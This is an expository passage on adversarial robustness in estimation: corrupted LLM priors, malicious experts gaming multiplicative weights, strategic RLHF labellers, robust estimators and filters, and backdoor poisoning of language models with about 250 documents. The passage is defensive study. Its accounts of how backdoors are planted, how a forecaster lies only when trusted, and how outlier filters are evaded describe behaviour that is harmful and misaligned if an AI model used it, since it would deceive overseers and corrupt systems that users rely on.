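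An attacker could corrupt a prior supplied by a language model by editing the notes that explain a data set, without changing the data or the model. An experiment by Zou and Liu shows how, although no attacker took part. They took recent New York house sales, gave the columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. The model followed the descriptions in all 20 rearrangements of a follow-up test. The resulting priors were more than twice as far from the truth, and predictions were 10% worse than with a vague prior.

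Meaningful column names gave some protection. When Zou and Liu kept the original names and shuffled only the descriptions, the prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems. When the names were meaningless, such as X1 to X8 in an energy efficiency data set, the prior followed the shuffled descriptions, and predictions were up to 53% worse than with a vague prior. Letting the data determine the prior's width limited this harm to 8.6%, and a robust mixture to 7.9%.

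A simple accept-or-reject rule did less well. Zou and Liu's version accepts the language model's prior if it is close enough to a preliminary estimate from the data. It rejected almost all the priors from the wrongly described New York data, but in the outside tests it accepted one for air quality that made predictions 17.5% worse. They also warn that these safeguards cannot detect a prior biased in the same direction as the data, so someone who could bias both would avoid detection.

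Consulting several models would have been a weak defence because their errors were very similar. The correlations between errors ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers and rewordings of the question, and from 0.89 to 0.99 between the two companies' models. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Much of the shared error arose because the models gave each feature's effect on its own instead of its effect with the other features held fixed. Most of the experiments used only the smaller model, and Zou and Liu did not test whether the errors of different frontier models are as closely related.

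The pressure example shows the danger of treating such answers as independent. Suppose 20 answers all put the pressure at 10.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. One of them alone would move the estimate by 0.14. An analyst who counts them as 20 separate experts gives them a combined precision of 80, so the estimate moves by 0.44, with a claimed standard deviation of 0.11. The combined prior still passes the conflict check.

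### Test questions

When experts disagree, the analyst needs a way to decide whom to trust. Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* uses their performance on test questions. *Elicitation in the Classical Model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) explains that these *seed questions* come from the experts' own field, and that the experts don't know the answers but the analyst does or will learn them later.

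In a common version, an expert answers each question with three numbers, giving the true value a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. The analyst calculates how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to match the true values at least this badly. Suppose that over ten questions, five true values fall between one expert's lowest and middle numbers and five between the middle and highest. The probability is 55%. For a second, overconfident expert, three true values fall below the lowest number, three above the highest and two in each of the middle ranges, and the probability is only 0.2%. The analyst determines each expert's weight by multiplying this probability by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. The second expert's ranges would have to score about 300 times as high on that measure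 to get the same weight as the first.

Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions works well against overconfidence and ignorance. But a dishonest expert can answer the seed questions truthfully, earn a high weight, and lie on the question that matters. The lie will carry more weight the better the expert knows the field. The analyst could mix the seed questions with the real ones, but this protects against lying only if experts cannot tell them apart, and they may recognise which decisions their answers will affect.

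### A forecaster who lies at the right moments

When experts make repeated forecasts, the system can eventually check every forecast against the outcome. The *multiplicative weights* algorithm uses the results to adjust each expert's weight. Each expert predicts whether an event will happen, as 0 or 1, and the system's forecast is the weighted average of these predictions. After the outcome, the system multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a fixed factor below 1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The loss in each round is the distance between the system's forecast and the outcome.

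*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies this algorithm with one honest expert and one malicious one. The honest expert is right with probability μ. The malicious expert knows every outcome in advance and tries to maximize the system's total loss. The paper relates the problem to causative attacks and gives examples such as false film ratings and a compromised sensor in a network.

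If the malicious expert must plan every answer before the first round, always lying is close to the best strategy in the long run. The system soon gives that expert's answers almost no weight, and its average loss approaches 1 − μ, the same as if it had trusted the honest expert alone. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves that a malicious expert who can react to events can raise the long-run average loss above 1 − μ, but not above 1 − μ².

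The dishonest experts' strategy is to lie, rebuild trust, and lie again. In one example, the honest expert is right 80% of the time, all experts start with equal weights, and each mistake halves an expert's weight before the weights are rescaled.

- At a weight of 1/2, the malicious expert lies. If the honest expert is right, the loss is 1/2 and the malicious expert's weight falls to 1/3. If both are wrong, the loss is 1 and the weights stay the same.
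- At a weight of 1/3, the malicious expert tells the truth. If the honest expert is also right, there is no loss. If the honest expert is wrong, the loss is 2/3 and the malicious expert's weight returns to 1/2.

Over many rounds, the malicious expert has a weight of 1/2 one-fifth of the time. The average loss is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.133 = 0.227, compared with 0.2 for the honest expert alone. The malicious expert lies in only 20% of rounds, so both experts have an 80% success rate, and an analyst who looked only at their records would have no reason to prefer either. The malicious expert does harm because it lies only when its weight is at its higher level.

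Harsher penalties make this worse. If each mistake cuts an expert's weight to a tenth of its value, the same strategy gives an average loss of 0.265. The malicious expert loses more trust after a lie, but regains all of it the next time only the honest expert is wrong.

Bayraktar and colleagues instead make the penalties milder over time. In round t, the system multiplies the weight of an expert who was wrong by

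e^(−√(8 ln 2 / t))

This is about 0.09 in the first round, 0.79 in round 100 and 0.98 in round 10,000. No strategy can then keep the long-run average loss above 1 − μ. With μ at 80%, the guaranteed limit on the average loss does not fall below the example's 0.227 until about round 2,000, and it is 0.212 after 10,000 rounds.

Average loss is also the wrong measure if one forecast matters much more than the rest. A malicious expert could tell the truth for 100 rounds while the honest expert made about 20 mistakes. Even with the milder penalties, the malicious expert would then typically have more than 99.9% of the weight. A single lie would make the system's forecast almost completely wrong but hardly change its average loss. The seed questions have the same weakness.

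### Labellers who exaggerate

Preferences, unlike forecasts, have no correct answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method for training language models, people compare pairs of responses and say which is better. Developers use these labels to estimate what people value, then train the model to produce it. The labels are historical records supplied by experts on their own preferences. A labeller who wants to influence the result has a reason to misreport those preferences.

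*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models each labeller as giving a weight to every feature of a response, such as its accuracy or length, and valuing the response at the weighted sum of its features. The training method estimates these weights from the labellers' comparisons of responses, then chooses the behaviour with the highest average value across labellers.

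In one of their examples, the first labeller cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Response A scores ½ on both features. Response B scores ¾ on feature 1 and zero on feature 2. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 to B's ¾. If the first labeller pretends to dislike feature 2 as strongly as they like feature 1, A's apparent total falls to ½ and B wins with ¾. The first labeller's true benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the second labeller gets nothing.

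One dishonest labeller can destroy almost all the value. Suppose eleven labellers can each report a weight of at most 1. Ten care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. The eleventh cares only about politeness but claims to care only about length, with a weight of 1.

| | Accuracy | Politeness | Length | Apparent total value | True total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
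| Response B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

The system chooses B, although nobody cares about length. The liar gains 0.01 and the others lose 0.99 in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that the result can be "almost arbitrarily bad", though the loss still cannot exceed the most value that any response could provide.

A dishonest labeller can exaggerate a preference without reporting a number, because the training method infers the strength of a preference from how consistently the labeller chooses. In the standard model of such comparisons, a labeller who gives accuracy a weight of 0.1 picks the more accurate of two responses about 52% of the time when they differ by one unit of accuracy. To simulate a weight of 1 on length, the dishonest labeller picks the longer response 73% of the time when the two differ by one unit of length.

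### The price of honesty

A rule is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Such rules exist, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof rule with k labellers achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible total value.

The proof treats the choice of behaviour as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if an election can have three or more outcomes, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is to let one fixed voter decide. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth almost 1 to each. The second choice is worth nearly 10 in total, but a rule that follows one labeller, even one chosen at random, picks that labeller's favourite, which is worth only about 1 in total.

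Other researchers have designed payments that reward labellers for honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical. They instead restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

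Suppose five labellers give length weights of −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The median is 0.1, so the system favours longer responses. The first labeller would prefer shorter ones, but reporting −50 instead of −0.4 leaves the median at 0.1, and reporting anything above 0.1 would raise it. If the system used the average, reporting −50 would change the result from 0.06 to about −9.9. In the example with eleven labellers, the median weight on length is zero, so the system would choose the accurate response.

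Some incentive to lie remains because the system estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of behaviour the system might adopt, because a lie could lead it to behave quite differently from the best behaviour. Ordinary RLHF guarantees require good coverage only of the best behaviour.

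The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the system can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. Under that assumption, the sign of each median determines whether the system should provide more or less of that feature. But real features are often linked. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer, so a labeller who wants more detail might have a reason to lie about length.

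Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the chosen behaviour approaches the best possible as the numbers of labellers and comparisons increase. With k labellers each making n comparisons, one part of the error bound shrinks as 1/√k, but another grows as k/√n, so doubling the number of labellers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part constant. The proof also assumes that the median and the average converge in a large group. That is true if preferences are distributed symmetrically, but it can fail if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so more of the feature would increase total value, but the median is −0.1 however many labellers there are, so the system would provide less of it.

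A strategyproof rule removes the reward for lying, but that does not deter someone who wants to do damage. The median still limits what one such person can do. But the guarantee covers only labellers who act alone, so several who coordinate, or one person using several accounts, can move the median.

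## Fitting a model to partly corrupted records

Taking the median of the labellers' weights works because most labellers are honest. The same reasoning applies to any model fitted to historical records, and statisticians have worked out how much an attacker can achieve by corrupting a fraction ε of those records. Their guarantees are strongest for averages and much weaker against an attacker who wants a model to misbehave only on rare inputs. Such an attack can take as few as 250 documents in a corpus of billions of words.

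### One measurement per record

Huber's compromise between the average and the median belongs to a family of estimators known as *M-estimators*. An M-estimator is the value t that solves

ψ(x₁ − t) + … + ψ(xₙ − t) = 0

where the xs are the records and the function ψ determines how hard each record pulls on the estimate. If ψ(u) = u, the solution is the average. If ψ(u) is 1 for positive deviations and −1 for negative ones, the solution is the median. Huber's ψ equals u up to a cut-off k and stays at k (or −k) beyond it, so a record a thousand units away pulls no harder than one k units away.

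Huber proved in 1964 that this estimator has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples if the clean records are normal and the contamination is symmetric around their centre. The best cut-off falls as ε rises, from 1.95 standard deviations for 1% corruption to 1.40 for 5% and 1.14 for 10%.

The *influence function*, another idea of Hampel's, measures how much a bad record can move an estimate. In the definition that Bayraktar and Lai use, a small fraction ε of the records takes the value x. The influence of x is the resulting change in the estimate divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero. For the average, the influence is the distance from x to the centre, which has no limit. For an M-estimator with one unknown, it is proportional to ψ, so a bounded ψ gives a bounded influence. The table compares three estimators for normal records with a standard deviation of 1.

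| Estimator | Extra variance on clean records | Largest influence | Error when 5% of records are far too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | unlimited | unlimited |
| Huber's, with a cut-off of 1.4 | 5% | 1.67 | 0.09 |
| Median | 57% | 1.25 | 0.07 |

An attacker has no reason to keep the contamination symmetric, so the last column shows the bias when all of it is on one side. No estimator can guarantee a smaller bias than the median's. When two normal distributions are 0.13 standard deviations apart, 5% fake records are just enough to make them indistinguishable, under the same limit that Barni and Tondi's defender faced. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least half that gap for one of the two distributions.

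### Four hundred measurements per record

Most models have more than one unknown. Suppose 400 pressure sensors share a calibration log of 100,000 records, each listing every sensor's reading at a known pressure of 10. Every sensor has a gain of 1, so genuine readings centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. But an attacker has faked 10,000 of the records so that every sensor reads about 11 in each of them.

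No single reading looks odd, because 11 is only one standard deviation too high. A fake record as a whole does not look odd either, because it is about as far from the true centre as a genuine one. That distance is the square root of the sum of the record's squared deviations, and for a genuine record it is about √400 = 20. A fake record has 400 deviations of about 1, so its distance is also about 20, and deleting the most distant records would not remove the fakes.

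The fakes raise each sensor's average reading by 0.1 and its median by 0.14. The *coordinatewise median*, which takes the median of each measurement separately, has a total error here of 0.14 × √400 = 2.8. In general, its worst-case error grows in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of measurements per record. The error matters when the analyst uses the sensors together, because one live reading from each of the 400 sensors gives the pressure with a standard error of 0.05, and a shared error of 0.14 is nearly three times that.

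The error of the geometric median, which ANTIDOTE used to centre its traffic data, can also grow with √d (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). The *Tukey median* does better. Any plane through a point divides the records in two, and the Tukey median is the point whose most uneven division is as even as possible. Its error stays proportional to ε however many measurements there are, but finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* quotes Huber's complaint in 1997 that none of the recently proposed methods seemed practical for a regression with 2,000 records and 50 variables.

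### The filter

The fake records do harm because their errors are all in the same direction. If each were 20 units off in a random direction, the errors would nearly cancel, and the average would move by only about 0.02.

Errors in the same direction also increase the variance. If a fraction ε of the records moves the average by δ in some direction, those records must lie about δ/ε from the truth along it, so they add roughly ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the calibration log, the direction is "all sensors high together". The analyst finds a record's position along it by adding up the 400 deviations and dividing by 20. Genuine records have a variance of 1 on this scale, while the fakes all lie at about 20. The variance of the whole log in this direction is 37.

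Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, used this fact to build the first fast estimators whose error does not grow with the number of measurements. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently published a method whose error grows very slowly. The simplest version of the *filter* assumes that clean records are normal, with a variance of 1 in every direction:

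1. Calculate the average of the records and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close enough to 1, report the average and stop. The allowance above 1 is proportional to ε log(1/ε).
3. Otherwise, measure each record's position along that direction. Find a distance from the average beyond which there are many more records than a normal distribution would produce.
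4. Delete the records beyond that distance and return to step 1.

The first pass removes every fake that reads 11. A more careful attacker might take ordinary noisy records and add only 0.15 to each reading, so that the fakes score around 3 instead of 20. A normal distribution would put about 930 of the 100,000 records more than 2.6 units from the average along this direction, but the log has about 6,500 there. Deleting them has the following effect:

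| | Before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine records | 90,000 | 88,867 |
| Fake records | 10,000 | 4,602 |
| Variance in the suspect direction | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Total error of the average | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The filter stops with nearly half the fakes still in the log because the remaining variance is within its allowance. These fakes do little damage, since an error of 0.13 shared among 400 sensors is less than 0.007 per sensor, which is far too small to matter in a live estimate.

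Diakonikolas and Kane prove that when the clean records have normal tails, at least two-thirds of the records deleted in each pass are fake, so each pass lowers the share of fake records in the log. In the example, 83% of the deleted records were fake.

The network traffic detector treated the directions of greatest variance as normal, whereas the filter treats unexpected variance as suspect. The filter can do this only because the analyst knows how much clean records should vary. Real traffic varies far more in some directions than in others, so this version of the filter would delete ordinary peaks. An analyst who doesn't know the variances and correlations can estimate them by applying the same idea to products of pairs of measurements, but the number of records needed then grows with d² instead of d, a factor of 400 for these sensors.

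### The error that remains

With n records, the filter's error is at most a constant multiple of

√(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε)

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which is about 0.06 for the calibration log. The second is the attacker's contribution, which does not depend on d. No method can make that contribution smaller than a constant multiple of ε, because the argument about two nearby normal distributions works in any number of dimensions. The filter's second term therefore exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √log(1/ε), apart from constants. This factor is about 1.5 when ε is 10% and 2.6 when it is 0.1%. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a later filter that removes the factor when the attacker can only add records. If the attacker can also replace records, there is evidence that no fast algorithm can remove it.

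These rates depend on what the analyst can assume about the clean records, which do not always have normal tails. The microcredit profits, for example, did not. Suppose the analyst knows only that the variance of the clean records is at most 1. A sensor might then give 99% of its genuine readings at 10 and the other 1% at 20, for a true average of 10.1. An attacker who replaces the high readings with ordinary ones lowers the average to 10, and the analyst cannot tell from the log that the high readings existed. The best possible error is then proportional to √ε, which is 0.1 when ε is 1%. A version of the filter that chooses its cut-off at random achieves this rate. If the analyst can assume nothing about the clean records, no guarantee is possible, because the missing 1% could have had any values.

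The analyst doesn't need to know ε exactly. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a series of values and using a separate test to choose between the results. This loses little accuracy.

A robust average can also protect more complicated models. Many methods fit a model by repeatedly calculating which parameter change would improve the fit to each record, then applying the average change. Replacing the ordinary average with a filtered one limits the attacker's influence at every step. Another approach is to search for the subset of records that gives the best fit, assuming the rest are fake. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* proves that this search is NP-complete even for a very simple classifier, and that getting arbitrarily close to the best answer is intractable in general.

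### Simulated records and a genetic map

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, used a laptop to test the filter on simulated records, 10% of them fake, with 100 to 400 measurements each. The filter's error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the genuine records. The errors of the ordinary average, the geometric median and a method that deletes distant records all grew with the number of measurements per record.

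With the cautious thresholds from the theory, the filter often removed no outliers, so the researchers first had to tune the cut-off until it deleted roughly a fraction ε of the records. They also chose the distributions that the fakes came from, and an attacker who knew how they tuned the filter might do better.

Another test used genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. Earlier work had shown that plotting these people by the first two principal components of their genetic data produces a rough map of Europe. Adding false records ruined the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed some genuine records, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey, and only four people in the data were from Turkey. A small genuine group can look just like an attack, so a model fitted to filtered records may fail for the people already least represented.

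### When most records are false

The limit on breakdown points implies that no single estimate can be reliable if more than half the records are false. Suppose only a fifth of one sensor's calibration readings are genuine, and they centre on 8. The attacker has arranged the rest in four groups of the same size and shape, centred on 2, 4, 6 and 10. The analyst can't tell which group is genuine, but can report all five centres and know that one of them is right.

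Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied this approach in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). In *list-decodable learning*, the analyst produces a short list of answers that should include a good one. In the *semi-verified* model, the analyst also has a few trusted records, known to be genuine, and uses them to choose from the list. The average of ten trusted calibration readings would be within 1 unit of the truth 99.8% of the time, which is close enough to choose between groups 2 units apart.

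For one sensor, those ten readings would give a fair estimate without the rest of the log. Trusted data help more when there are many measurements. With 400 sensors, the average of ten trusted records has a total error of about √(400/10) = 6.3. But the analyst can take candidate estimates from the untrusted records and use the trusted average only to choose between them. To compare two candidates, the analyst checks which is nearer to that average along the line joining them, and the average's error in that one direction is just 0.32. As *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains, the analyst therefore needs far fewer trusted records than there are measurements.

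The attacker can make the choice less useful by placing false records close to the genuine group to shift its centre, instead of building separate groups. According to the same paper, earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the final estimate was rough even when the trusted records identified the best candidate.

### Small changes to every record

The filter's guarantees assume that most records are untouched. Bayraktar and Lai consider an attacker who can alter every record, but only by a small amount on average. They define the *adversarial influence function* as the largest change the attacker can cause in the estimate, divided by the size of the alterations, as that size shrinks to zero. They find that the estimators that do best by this measure protect poorly against outliers, and they derive the best compromises between the two kinds of robustness.

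The median shows why there is a conflict. Suppose the calibration readings have a standard deviation of 1, and the root-mean-square change across the whole log can be at most 0.1. The attacker can move the average by at most 0.1, by adding 0.1 to every reading. To move the median, the attacker raises the 16% of readings just above it to 0.42 above the old median. Half the readings are still below the old median, so the new median is 0.42 higher. Each change is less than half the noise's standard deviation. For a sensor with a true gain of 0.8, calibrated at a pressure of 10, this attack would raise the estimated gain to 0.842, and a later pressure of 10 would appear to be 9.5.

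Huber's estimator with a cut-off of 1.4 would move by only about 0.11. It does nearly as well as the average here and nearly as well as the median against gross outliers.

### A few hundred documents

For some attacks, the number of corrupted records matters more than their share of the data. Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. On that assumption, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more documents.

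Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and generally gave the larger models more training text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger phrase. Here, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

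The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoors also became effective at similar stages of training.

In other settings too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in a partly trained model, to make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned *fine-tuning*, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

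This is consistent with the theory of robust averages, which limits how far a corrupted fraction ε of the records can move a quantity that depends on all of them. A model's behavior after a trigger phrase depends mostly on the records that contain the phrase, and the attacker wrote all of those. The calibration log can have the same weakness. If the technician never tested pressures above 20 and the analyst fits a separate gain for that range, ten fake entries at a pressure of 25 will completely determine that gain, whether the log has a thousand other entries or a million.

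Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean text gives so little protection partly because larger models learn from fewer examples. They also think a model may need a certain number of training steps on poisoned text. When they put many poisoned examples in each step, the attack needed more of them in total.

An attacker could probably plant 250 documents relatively easily. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who estimated in 2023 that an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical collection of training text, or about 1,700 times the share of training data poisoned for the 13-billion-parameter model.

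It is less clear whether such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training. They also chose simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, partly because they could measure them without fine-tuning. A more complex behaviour might require more poisoned documents.

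### Looking for backdoors in the training data

Researchers have adapted the filter to search for backdoors. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned a standard set of small images that has 5,000 examples of each of ten kinds of object. Adding 250 mislabelled images, 5% of one label's examples, made a classifier misread about 90% of test images that contained the trigger, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images.

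The filter could not find the poisoned images from their pixels because ordinary pictures vary too much. Tran and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the poisoned data and examined its *learned representation*, the list of numbers that one of its later layers calculates for each image. The trigger strongly predicts the label the attacker chose, so training amplifies it in this representation. For each label, they found the direction in which the representations varied most and deleted the images farthest along it, which often removed every poisoned image. They then trained a new classifier on the remaining images, and it misclassified images with the trigger about as rarely as one trained on clean data.

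Tran and colleagues also tried existing methods that use robust averages while fitting the model, but could not reliably find the poisoned images with them. These methods protect overall accuracy, which a backdoor does not reduce.

The mathematical guarantee behind this defence still depends on the corrupted fraction. It requires the average clean and poisoned representations to be at least

√(6/ε)

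standard deviations apart. For ε = 5%, this is 11 standard deviations. For the 0.00016% in the largest language model, it would be about 1,900. The filter may work in cases that the guarantee doesn't cover, but the trend favours the attacker. As the training data grow, a fixed number of poisoned records adds less and less to the variance, while Souly and colleagues found that the attack works about as well as before.

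A defence based on density could work better with more data. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* analyses DBSCAN, which keeps records that have enough close neighbours and discards isolated ones. If the number of fakes is fixed and they lie well away from the genuine records, more genuine data make the genuine regions denser and the fakes easier to pick out. The amount of data needed grows with the number of directions in which the records really vary. The paper cites a 2017 finding by Steinhardt and colleagues that data with many dimensions give attackers more room to evade outlier removal.

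### Certified defences

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attacker who changed fewer than a stated number of training records could have altered a particular prediction. The proof need not assume anything about the clean records or the attacker's method.

Voting is one way to obtain such a proof. The analyst divides the training records into 1,001 parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on each record's content, then trains a separate classifier on each part and takes the majority vote. An added record goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 700 classifiers label an email as legitimate and 301 label it as spam. Changing 199 votes would still leave a majority of 501 to 500, so an attacker would have to add at least 200 records to reverse the result. Replacing a record can change two votes, because it removes a record from one part and adds one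 to another.

This guarantee covers triggers as well as ordinary inputs, and it is stated as a number of records, which is the right measure for attacks like those of Souly and colleagues. But to withstand 250 added records, the winning label needs a lead of more than 500 votes, so there must be more than 500 classifiers. With 1,001, each is trained on only about a thousandth of the data and is likely to be less accurate, and every prediction requires running all of them. For a language model, that would mean a thousand weaker models voting on every word. The certificate also shows only that added records could not have changed the vote, so the prediction could still be wrong if the original records were.

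## Designing an estimator for a set of possible models

An analyst who has inherited only the figure "gain = 1", or an expert's prior, has no records to filter. The analyst can still allow for the model being wrong. The method is to draw an *ambiguity set* around the assumed model, containing every model that seems possible, and choose the minimax estimator, whose worst performance across the set is least bad. For squared error, it is the estimator g that minimises

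max over models Q in the set of E_Q[(X − g(Y))²]

where Y is the data and E_Q is an average under model Q. Sihag and Tajer's list of alternatives was a finite set of this kind. The sets below contain every model within some distance, the *radius*, of the assumed model, which is the *centre*.

Suppose the prior for the pressure has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the gain is 1, and the analyst takes one reading. The standard deviation of the noise could be anything from 1 to 2. If it is 2, the best estimator moves a fifth of the way from 10 to the reading, and its average squared error is 0.8. The same estimator does better with less noise, so 0.8 is its worst case. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, because none beats 0.8 when the noise is 2. A noise level of 2 is therefore the *least favourable model*, the one under which even the best estimator does worst. The analyst can solve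 many minimax problems this way, by finding the least favourable model and using the ordinary estimator for it. This estimator is less accurate than it could be when the noise is lower. If the noise is really 1, its error is 0.68, while an analyst who knew the noise level could have achieved 0.5.

### Clipping the likelihood ratio

The earliest result of this kind concerns a test between two models. Suppose readings have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 1. A reading of x adds x − 0.5 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a reading of 10 adds 9.5. Nine readings of 0 and one of 10 give a total of 9 × (−0.5) + 9.5 = 5, so the single reading of 10 outweighs the other nine, and the data favour a mean of 1 by 148 to 1.

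Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, proposed limiting how much any reading can contribute. Any ratio above a limit c″ counts as c″, and any ratio below a limit c′ counts as c′. The limits depend on the ambiguity sets. Huber allowed a fraction ε of each distribution to be arbitrary, as in the contamination model of 1964. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, give the equation for the upper limit:

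(1 − ε) × [P₀(ratio < c″) + P₁(ratio ≥ c″)/c″] = 1

Here P₀ and P₁ are probabilities under means of 0 and 1. For ε = 5%, the solution is c″ = 2.59, and by symmetry c′ = 1/2.59. The limits are ±0.95 on the log scale, so the test treats any reading above 1.45 as 1.45 and any reading below −0.45 as −0.45. The ten readings now give a total of −4.5 + 0.95 = −3.55, which favours a mean of 0 by 35 to 1.

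The limits come from the least favourable pair of models. If the mean is 0, an opponent does most harm by placing the 5% of contamination above 1.45, in the amounts that keep the likelihood ratio there at 2.59. If the mean is 1, the most harmful contamination is the mirror image of this, below −0.45. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) describes the intuition as making the two distributions "as similar as possible". The clipped test is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for this pair, and Huber proved that it is minimax for both kinds of error. On clean data, it needs only about 4% more readings than the unclipped test to reach the same moderate error rates.

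As ε grows, the two limits move closer, meeting at ε = 27.7%. At that point the two sets overlap and no reading contributes anything. This value of ε is Barni and Tondi's critical fraction for added records, d/(1 + d), with d = 0.38.

Huber did not explain how to set the test's thresholds for a chosen false-alarm rate. Saha and Ramdas control this rate with a running score that starts at 1 and, if the first hypothesis is true, does not grow on average under any contamination the set allows. Such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the analyst can check it after every reading and reject the hypothesis if it reaches 20. The guarantee holds even if the contamination of each reading depends on the earlier ones. Vallinayagam and colleagues extended Huber's theory to an adversary who can only delete data, and found explicit formulas for the least favourable pair. *Beyond least-favorable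 distribution pairs* (2026) develops an adaptive sequential test for data with finitely many possible values, with guarantees on how long it takes to stop.

### A set in which the usual estimator is still best

Levy and Nikoukhah (2004), in *Robust least-squares estimation with a relative entropy constraint*, studied estimation with a different set. It contains every joint distribution of X and the data whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assumed model is at most c. If the assumed model is normal and the estimator can use all the observations, the minimax estimator is the one the analyst would have used anyway. Only the error that the analyst can guarantee changes. With one unknown, the guaranteed squared error is r times the usual one, where r is the solution above 1 of

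½ (r − 1 − ln r) = c

For c = 0.01, r is 1.21. For c = 0.1 it is 1.77, and for c = 1 it is 4.51.

The least favourable model keeps every mean, the variance of the data, and the covariance between X and the data, and raises only the variance of X. The usual estimator doesn't depend on that variance once the other quantities are fixed. With one pressure reading and c = 0.1, this model raises the squared error from 0.5 to 0.89. An opponent who instead shifted X away from the estimate, at the same divergence, would raise it only to 0.6. The least favourable model also leaves the distribution of the readings as the analyst expects, so no test on the readings could reveal it.

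This result does little to help the analyst with the doctored calibration log. With 100 readings, an assumed gain of 1, a true gain of 0.8, and a prior centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence between the true and assumed models is 202. A set that large gives r = 411, which raises the guaranteed squared error from 0.0099 to 4.07. The guarantee is sound and quite tight, since the actual average squared error is 3.97. But preparing for the attack has changed only the margin of error, and the analyst still reports about 8 when the pressure is 10. An analyst who had chosen c = 1 would have guaranteed a squared error of 0.045, about a ninetieth of the actual average.

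The usual estimator is no longer optimal when the analyst must make each estimate before later observations arrive. The minimax estimator then penalises large errors more heavily than squared error does. Levy and Nikoukhah, in *Robust Least-Squares Filtering With a Relative Entropy Constraint*, characterise this estimator through equations that do not appear to have a closed-form solution.

In a later paper, *Robust State Space Filtering under Incremental Model Perturbations* (2010), Levy and Nikoukhah gave each time step its own limit on divergence. With one limit for the whole period, the opponent could use nearly all of it at the moment when the model is most vulnerable. They considered this too pessimistic, since modellers usually take equal care over every step. That is reasonable for honest modelling errors, but a deliberate attacker would look for such a moment.

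They also point out that a divergence limit treats relationships without noise as certain. If a sensor had no noise, the divergence between a gain of 0.999 and a gain of 1 would be infinite, so no finite limit would allow for both.

### Separate radii for the prior and the noise

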